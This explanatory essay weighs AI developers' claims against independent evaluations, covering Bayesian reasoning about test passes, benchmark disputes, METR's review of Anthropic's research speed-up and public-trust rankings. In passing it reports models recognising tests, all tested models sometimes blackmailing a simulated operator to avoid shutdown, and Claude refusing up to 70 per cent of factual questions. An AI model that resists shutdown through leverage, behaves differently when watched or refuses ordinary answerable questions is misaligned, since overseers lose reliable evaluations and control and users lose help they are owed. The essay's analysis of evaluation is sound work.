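Some evaluators have acknowledged that their results were weak evidence. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. A reader should count that as neither a pass nor a failure. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotage in its tests, but advised caution because models increasingly recognise tests and its own tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. Both problems make it easier for a bad model to pass.

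A test also loses its value when every new model gets the top score. A security blogger's reading of Anthropic's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate its research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

When tests no longer give clear results, developers may turn to the opinions of their staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even honest answers would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 if staff at a riskier company would have given similar ones.

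### When a pass is worth less than it seems

The table shows how far a reader should trust each developer after a pass on the strong test, under different conditions.

| Conditions of the pass | Well-regarded developer | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral body chose the evaluator | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| There is an even chance that the developer chose an evaluator whose test is weak | 0.93 | 0.68 |
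| The developer could try three evaluators and publish only a pass | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| A second, independent evaluator also passes the system | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| A second evaluator with similar methods also passes it | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| There is a 30 per cent chance that the result does not apply to the deployed system | 0.92 | 0.72 |

When a developer picks its own evaluator, the reader has to allow for the chance that it picked a lenient one. If a strict test passes a bad system 10 per cent of the time, an even chance that the test was weak raises that to 30 per cent. Secretly trying several strict evaluators has a similar effect, since a bad system has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least one of three such tests. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Until such terms exist, readers will have reason to trust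 a pass less, which hurts unknown developers more, even honest ones.

A second evaluator adds most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) assumes that the results of new tests are independent of old ones at the same level of severity. Passing two strong tests would then multiply the odds by 9.5 each time, or by about 90 in total. But evaluators may use the same benchmarks or harness, or rely on the same information from the developer, and a model that recognises one evaluator's tests may well recognise another's. Suppose a bad system that has passed the first evaluator's test has a 70 per cent chance of passing the second's. The second pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. A pass on a weak test with independent errors would add more, multiplying the odds by 1.9.

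The same problem can affect the starting probability. If a developer has a good reputation because it passed earlier versions of a test, a weakness in that test has already inflated that reputation. A reader who trusts the developer more after another pass on the same test is partly counting the same evidence twice.

Customers may also get something different from what the evaluator tested. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), a paper on safety engineering, updates a starting belief with test results in much the same way, but it assumes that the safety case shows the testing to be representative of actual operation. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the result doesn't apply, the reader should use the starting probability in that 30 per cent of cases. For the unknown developer this gives 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.72.

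An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing the final version, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the safeguards also have to be running. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, those filters were off in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An accurate test of the filtered product could still have given a false picture of those chats.

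### When a test replaces a name and when it needs one

An unknown developer that passes the strong test reaches 0.86, higher than an untested developer with a good reputation. The buyer is then relying on the test instead of the developer's reputation, and so has to trust the evaluator. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier market experiments in which sellers earned sizable premiums when a credible third party verified their goods. A certificate from an unknown evaluator would raise trust much less, because buyers couldn't tell whether its test was strong or weak.

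A test result can best replace a developer's reputation when the test covers nearly everything the reader cares about. Safety tests seldom do, since a system's safety also depends on things like how quickly the company responds to an attack. Suppose a system is safe only if its tested and untested parts are both sound, and the two are independent. A strong pass raises the probability that the tested part is sound from 0.60 to 0.93. If the developer's record gives the untested part a 0.90 chance of being sound, the probability that the whole system is safe rises from 0.54 to 0.84. If that chance is only 0.50, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.47. The pass adds 30 percentage points for the developer with the better record and 17 for the other, so a good reputation makes the test more valuable.

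Evaluators rely on developers' word in a similar way. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about factors that could have made the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers increased its confidence in the measurements, which they could do only to the extent that METR believed OpenAI.

METR also applied its conclusions about GPT-5 to a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because it saw no changes to the architecture or training incentives that would matter for the risks in question. The earlier evaluation gave METR a better starting point than the company's name alone. But this reasoning depends on how well the evaluator knows what changed, and much of that information has to come from the developer.

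A reputation can fill a gap in the evidence about a quality only if it concerns that same quality. A record of excellent coding models is weak evidence of how a company handles incidents. Even a relevant reputation doesn't rule out honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's months without filters.

### Three readers with different costs of error

How sure a reader needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If relying on a good system brings a gain *G* and relying on a bad one a loss *L*, with nothing gained or lost by declining, it makes sense to rely on a system when

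**p/(1 − p) > L/G,**

where *p* is the probability that the system is good.

A company choosing a coding model can switch models within weeks, so it may lose no more from a bad choice than it gains from a good one. In that case it only needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of its choice, and a weak pass is enough to give it that much confidence in an unknown developer. The company can also try the model on its own work, which may be more informative than a published score. If it plans to run the code without checking for security holes, it could lose nine times as much from a bad choice as it gains from a good one, and it would need to be 90 per cent sure.

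The company also has to choose the figure that matches how it will use the model. METR's 2025 time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer figure may suit a team that reviews all the model's work and can discard failures, but a team that leaves the model unsupervised should give more weight to the shorter one.

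Real users don't follow Bayes' rule closely. Erlei and colleagues had participants decide, over ten rounds of each of three tasks, whether to hand a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, people used the systems too little when few were poor and too much when many were, and they learned little from experience. A label showing each system's accuracy helped them avoid poor ones, although it left out another aspect of quality. But even people with full information delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and so lost around 20 per cent of their potential earnings. The experiment didn't vary the makers' names, so it doesn't show how people weigh a test result against a developer's reputation.

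An insurer can accept a bad risk if the premium is high enough, so it mainly needs to know how much to charge. Suppose a system that misses the standard causes $10 million a year in expected claims and a good system causes none. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, cover should cost the well-regarded developer $2 million and the unknown one $6 million before any test. After both pass the strong test, the prices fall to about $260,000 and $1.4 million. The gap shrinks by almost three quarters, but the unknown developer now pays more than five times as much as its rival, up from three times. A developer's reputation can therefore still matter a great deal to an insurer after a strong test.

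Trout lists other ways for insurers to protect themselves, including monitoring customers, making them bear part of each loss and refusing cover. An insurer could also end cover when the developer changes the system, much as Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire once their assumptions no longer hold. Trout acknowledges that critics of insurance as regulation have found insurers underpricing risks to win market share. Such an insurer might welcome a weak test that made its low prices look justified.

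A regulator deciding on a release may face much more lopsided stakes. If releasing a dangerous system would do 99 times as much harm as releasing a sound one would do good, the regulator has to be 99 per cent sure that the system is sound. One strong pass is not enough for either developer. A second, independent pass raises the probability to 99.7 per cent for the well-regarded developer and 98.4 per cent for the unknown one, so the unknown developer needs a third. If the second evaluator shares the first one's blind spots, neither developer reaches 99 per cent.

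The regulator might prefer to ignore developers' reputations for safety, to be fair to newcomers or because it doubts that those reputations are accurate. If it started every developer at 0.40, it would need three independent strong passes from each. About 14 per cent of good systems would then fail at least one test, compared with 10 per cent if it required two passes. Ignoring reputations would therefore delay or block more good systems, and regulators may struggle to find three qualified evaluators whose methods are independent.

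## Developers' claims set beside independent results

How much to trust a developer's claims before its model has been independently tested depends partly on how well its earlier claims held up. Outsiders have checked some of those claims, and in several cases the developer's figure was accurate but misleading.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI previewed its o3 model, and Mark Chen, one of its research executives, said it could solve more than 25 per cent with a very large amount of computing. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it within days and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

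Luck is unlikely to explain the gap of 15 percentage points, which is about four times the standard error for samples of this size. OpenAI had probably used 180 problems, and Epoch used 290. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that the released model was a different one. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark results might differ.

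OpenAI's claim may therefore have been true of a model that nobody could buy. TechCrunch noted that the company's December chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later measured. But people remembered the 25 per cent figure, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it on the released product until four months later.

The benchmark's second problem was that OpenAI had paid for it, which Epoch disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train models on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have insisted on being more open. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, and a model that had memorised the answers should have scored well above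 10 per cent in April. In December, the funding was public, but OpenAI's access to the solutions and the verbal agreement were not.

Epoch then published the terms of the arrangement and began keeping some solutions from OpenAI. In the benchmark's hardest section, OpenAI had access to the solutions to 28 problems but not to another 20. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, the model solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Training on the solutions would have produced a higher success rate on the 28. This comparison is better evidence than OpenAI's promise because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

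### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that developers like to advertise. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported a rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second.

Meta had entered what its announcement called an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please voters. LMArena added the public version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, and released more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see how the experimental version had won votes. Many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis.

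Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. A spokesperson said Meta experimented with all kinds of custom variants. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not lead the Llama team and had left Meta to start his own company, but his account fits what LMArena found.

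*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the LMArena ranking before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to make public. Publishing only the highest score creates a bias even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some random error. The highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation were 10 rating points, a developer could gain about 20 points this way.

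LMArena replied that every developer was free to test several variants, and that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose own models competed on the site. New votes after a release would also remove much of the luck in a score, but not an advantage gained by tuning a model to voters' tastes, which was the main problem with Maverick. LMArena tightened its rules after that episode, but readers still have to check that the ranked model is the same as the released one.

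### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it is scored on whether it finishes and how efficiently it plays. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 per cent on a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

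OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which normally means that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show progress. The term fairly describes the 99.9 per cent score, but on the standard harness Astra missed more than a third of the available score. The foundation uses the standard result to compare developers, and said it was not claiming that the model had reached artificial general intelligence, or human-level ability across most tasks.

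Nobody disputes either score, since the same tester produced both. A customer who will use OpenAI's own tools may learn more from the higher score. The lower one is better for ranking Astra against a rival, unless the rival also had a harness built for it. Outsiders needed months to learn how much the test conditions mattered for o3, but they could see this for Astra on the day it was released.

### How fast Anthropic's research was going

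In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its Claude models produced a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. These precautions are expensive, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to conclude that it has not crossed it, and the staff who make that judgment may not notice the pressure.

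Anthropic invited METR to look into the question. METR worked with the company's data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An extract in Zvi's newsletter lists what METR could use, including scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR often met the two Anthropic researchers who probably knew most about measuring the speed-up. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases withheld relevant data.

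Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index rose fairly steadily until October 2025 and then climbed faster, at a rate METR estimated to be 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

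The October estimate is not a fair test of what Anthropic wrote in August, because it draws partly on newer evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, one that finished training in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. The risk report covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic's own published estimates also rose as it tested more models. It put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and later at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models.

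In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR also had the private version, and Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was therefore literally true, but few readers would have guessed a figure so close to 2, and the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In a passage quoted by NDTV, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

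METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, although it thought they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold. That threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arrives, so both judgments can be right. It would have been about as misleading to report that METR had contradicted Anthropic's safety claims as to report that METR had endorsed them.

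### Whether the doubling is real

The estimate depends heavily on where the faster period begins. Anthropic published figures for two starting points in April 2026, when it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth in the index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. A single strong model at the end of a short series can make a trend look very steep.

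The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a related objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord calculates that, after allowing for this jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. At the old rate of 15.5 points a year, the difference between 1.9 times and 1.4 times is about 8 points, so his estimate implies a one-off jump of roughly that size.

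Later models help decide between the two readings, because the index should keep rising steeply if the acceleration is lasting but slow down again if there was only a one-off jump. Zvi thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos but that the unreleased ones rule it out. METR also redid the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version still gave a factor of about two. But all these versions use a small number of models from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement across separate data would be.

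Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals had. The years from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and nobody knows whether progress on messier tasks has sped up as much.

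Outsiders can check part of the case using public data. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. Greenblatt's change of mind is less independent than Tadepalli's, because Redwood and METR often work together and he was partly relying on METR's judgment.

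METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its policy could then depend on whether the policy counts the whole increase or only the part due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and the findings together and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold.

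### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because making individuals faster doesn't make a company faster by the same factor. If staff do half of a project 12 times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for a model to train, takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. An employee could honestly report a factor of 12 at a company whose progress had less than doubled.

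Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticized an earlier figure of this kind. It objected that Anthropic seemed to be claiming a fourfold gain while publishing almost nothing about the survey behind it or how far the company believed the result, which left the public with a startling number it could not interpret. The post still regarded careful staff surveys as one of the best ways to measure the effect of models that nobody outside the company can use. METR's report supplied some of the missing context, because readers could compare the employees' estimates with a measure of the company's output.

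### Taking METR's word for it

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic redacted before publication. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the matter. He also wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and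 that many of them matched his own.

The second reason is serious. If a particular research method had doubled a developer's speed, publishing it would help every competitor, including the careless ones. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in what could be the largest public offering ever. It is hard to say which way that would bias the company, since rapid progress attracts investors but worries regulators.

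After METR's report, the public had to take METR's word rather than Anthropic's for how fast Anthropic's research was going. Infobae notes that METR itself admits readers must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has pointed out that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its case that Anthropic left in the report. A flaw in the published index would therefore not refute METR's conclusion, but METR cannot publish the rest of its case.

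METR is more credible than Anthropic on this subject because it accepts no payment for its assessments and has no costly precautions to avoid. But its estimate is not a measurement. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff disagreed about some of them. Even a reader who trusts METR completely should therefore accept its range of 1.3 to 3 rather than a firm figure of two. Zvi wants more people to see the evidence and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

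McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic first disclosed part of this in its filings for the share sale, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how their wording changed. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's report, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

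Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones, so it was not admitting that the August report was wrong. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, records that Anthropic did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that the two documents don't contradict each other, because the system card concerns a single model while the filing concerns where research is heading. An investor who read only the filing and a customer who read only the system card could still have formed very different impressions. Anthropic had not yet said what it would do about having met the threshold, only that it was evaluating the implications.

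### Earlier reviews of the same developer

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, with different results. METR (2025) examined a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or its customers'. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed after seeing redacted and unredacted drafts and other material.

METR's review in May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had concluded in its February risk report that the danger from automated research was very low, and METR did not think the report adequately supported this. METR criticised both the staff survey and the overall argument, which missed the possibility that research might speed up substantially at an earlier stage than Anthropic had considered. Events in the following months made that criticism look well founded. The conclusion about risk may still have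 been right, as METR itself judged of the July models.

Anthropic continued to invite METR back after the bad review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi judged that the company had volunteered much new information in its August report, some of it alarming, and he thought slightly better of Anthropic as a result, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. The August report also contained the understated speed-up, so a developer can be unusually open on most subjects and still choose its words carefully on the one that would harm it most.

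### When the results agreed

Independent tests often confirm developers' figures, but this attracts less attention. Anthropic reported that a rival's model scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis measured 60 per cent for the same model.

Anthropic had a reason to make its rival look worse, but its figure was only 2.1 percentage points lower. On a test of 100 tasks, the score of a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would vary by about 5 points between runs by chance alone. Small differences in the harness or computing budget could also explain the gap. A reader who relied on Anthropic's figure to compare the two models would have made little error.

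In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some external safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved, and published the results that August. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, though each company also knew that the other would be publishing a report on its models.

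Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which helped more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. All the models tested from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which kept their error rates low but made them less useful. Its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models did well when instructions conflicted, but were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than o3 and o4-mini. In response to the criticism of its models, OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in the meantime, had improved substantially in several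 of these areas.

Each company thus published results that favoured its competitor, which makes the findings hard to explain simply as mutual sabotage or mutual flattery. But each had developed its test methods while working on its own models, so the tests may have missed faults found only in the other's. Neither company could examine how the other handled incidents or used unreleased models.

### What a handful of cases can show

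These cases do not show how often developers mislead the public, because people hear about claims that proved wrong far more often than claims that held up. If one claim in ten were misleading, and journalists reported 80 per cent of the misleading claims but only 5 per cent of the rest, about 64 per cent of the claims in the news would be misleading.

There may also be a bias in the other direction. Developers know that outsiders can check a benchmark score for a public model, so they have a reason to be careful with it. They have less reason to be careful when they describe an unreleased model, an internal survey or the strength of a security system. If these claims are less reliable, most of the evidence will never become public, and the claims outsiders can check will make developers seem more reliable than they are.

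OpenAI's early o3 score and Meta's rating for Maverick both came from something other than the product on sale, and both made the developer look more capable. Anthropic's August statement concerned a threshold that would bring new obligations, and it made the company's progress look slower. All three impressions suited the developer, as one would expect if companies choose which true statements to emphasise. But three cases picked for their interest can't establish a pattern, and honest differences in method explain at least part of the gap in the o3 case.

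To estimate more fairly how many of developers' claims are misleading, researchers would start by listing every claim developers make in their system cards over a year. They would pick some at random, ask outsiders to repeat the tests, and publish all the results, including those that confirmed the claims. If 60 randomly chosen claims were all confirmed, readers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in twenty of the claims on the list were misleading. The list would have to include claims about internal systems, and developers would have to give outsiders access to check them.

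## Whether reputation follows measured quality

Outsiders can check a developer's claims one at a time, but a buyer who chooses by company name relies on an overall impression. Comparing that impression with quality requires two rankings of the same companies, one from opinion polls and one from tests or expert reviews. Polls are plentiful, though most measure trust in general. Measures of safety are scarcer and much easier to dispute.

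### What people think of the developers

Every year the news outlet Axios and the polling firm Harris rank the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. For the 2026 ranking, Harris asked 18,523 people in February and March to rate companies they said they knew (Axios, 2026). Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Each company's score comes from about 325 people and combines ratings of trust and character with less relevant ones, such as how well the business seems to be doing.

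Only people who know a company rate it, so Anthropic's 15th place in the Harris poll reflects the views of a minority. Morning Consult, a survey firm that sells daily brand tracking, polls 700 to 5,000 Americans a month about each brand, asking whether they trust it to do the right thing. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, found that 73 per cent had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April, while 17 per cent trusted it and 9 per cent did not.

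A company can also have a good general reputation without being trusted to judge its own products. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more to determine whether an Anthropic model was safe. Fourteen per cent chose Anthropic, 30 per cent chose the US government, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to answer. Almost nine in ten wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment.

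AI experts trust AI companies only slightly more than the public does. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59 per cent of the public and 55 per cent of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The question was about the industry as a whole, so the experts may still have had strong views about which companies were better.

There is much less public evidence on how businesses choose between developers. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports the analyst firm's own survey of 820 decision-makers in early 2026, in which 55 per cent named reliability and made-up answers as a challenge in adopting AI and 53 per cent named privacy and security. These concerns are about AI in general, so they don't show how much weight a firm gives to a developer's reputation when a test result conflicts with it.

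### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers' safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. These include how well models do on safety benchmarks, whether outsiders test them before release and how the company protects whistleblowers.

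The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in each domain they know about. The indicators have no fixed weights, so a reviewer may decide that one matters more than all the others in its domain. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the domains.

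Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. All nine did badly on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade in that domain was a D+ in the table of results but a C- in the text of the same document.

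The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. If one of four reviewers in a domain graded a company a whole letter lower, the company's overall score would fall by 1/24, or about 0.04. That is four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but about a ninth of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

A more serious objection is that the index partly rewards openness. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. Answering its questionnaire is one of the indicators, and the five companies that answered took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, or the answers may have earned them better grades. xAI failed to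 reply for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Someone who opposes the ban would not count this endorsement as a safety practice. The grades also describe companies more than products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify the safety of individual models, since they combine technical assessment with matters such as governance and transparency.

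### Comparing two rankings of six companies

Six developers appear in both the Morning Consult tracking and the AI Safety Index. Net trust in the table is the share of American adults who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The last column shows the square of the difference between a company's two ranks.

| Company (brand in the poll) | Trust / distrust / no opinion, % | Net trust | Trust rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Difference squared |
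|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 38 / 15 / 47 | 23 | 1 | 2.01 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 32 / 23 / 44 | 9 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 38 / 30 / 32 | 8 | 3 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 17 / 9 / 73 | 8 | 4 | 2.66 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 16 / 16 / 68 | 0 | 5 | 0.47 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 9 / 11 / 80 | −2 | 6 | 0.65 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* companies and *d* the difference between a company's two ranks,

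**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).**

The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. This moderate correlation is weak evidence of agreement, because about 30 per cent of the 720 possible rankings of six companies would give a correlation at least this far from zero in either direction.

With six companies, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders correlate that closely with a given ranking: the ranking itself, the five orders that swap one pair of neighbours, and the six that swap two separate pairs of neighbours. With 20 companies, a correlation of about 0.45 would be enough.

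The correlation is also fragile. Meta and Anthropic both have a net trust of 8 after rounding, and Laughlin lists Meta first. If Anthropic had been a fraction of a point ahead, the correlation would have been 0.71. Leaving out people with no opinion moves Anthropic to second place, behind Google, and raises the correlation to 0.77, which is still not significant.

Public trust in AI brands correlates more closely with name recognition than with safety grades. In Verasight's survey, 90 per cent of adults had heard of ChatGPT, 83 per cent of Gemini and 67 per cent of Meta's AI, compared with 51 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, and 31 per cent for DeepSeek. The correlation between this order and net trust is 0.84. This is partly arithmetical, because a brand that few people know cannot have high net trust among all adults. A trust ranking could therefore easily reflect which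 companies people have heard of.

Comparisons of trust with capability are also sensitive to small changes in ranking. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index averages the results of a set of tests. Both rate models, not companies, so a comparison has to use one model for each company, normally its best on the date of the poll. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic take the top three places and the other three companies take the rest, the correlation with net trust could range from 0.26 to 0.94, depending on the order within each group of three, which a single new release can change.

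Those three companies also have the best safety grades. If people trust them more than the others, the reason may be safer practices, better models or something else. Six companies are too few to tell which.

### Judging an answer without the maker's name

An experiment can separate the effect of a developer's name from the quality of its answers by changing only the name, which a comparison of rankings cannot do. Researchers would show the same answers to three groups, one seeing no name, one the true developer's name, and one a different developer's name. If an answer scored 7.0 without a name and 7.6 with one, the name would have added 0.6 points. Few published experiments do this with real AI developers, so the closest evidence comes from experiments that changed something slightly different.

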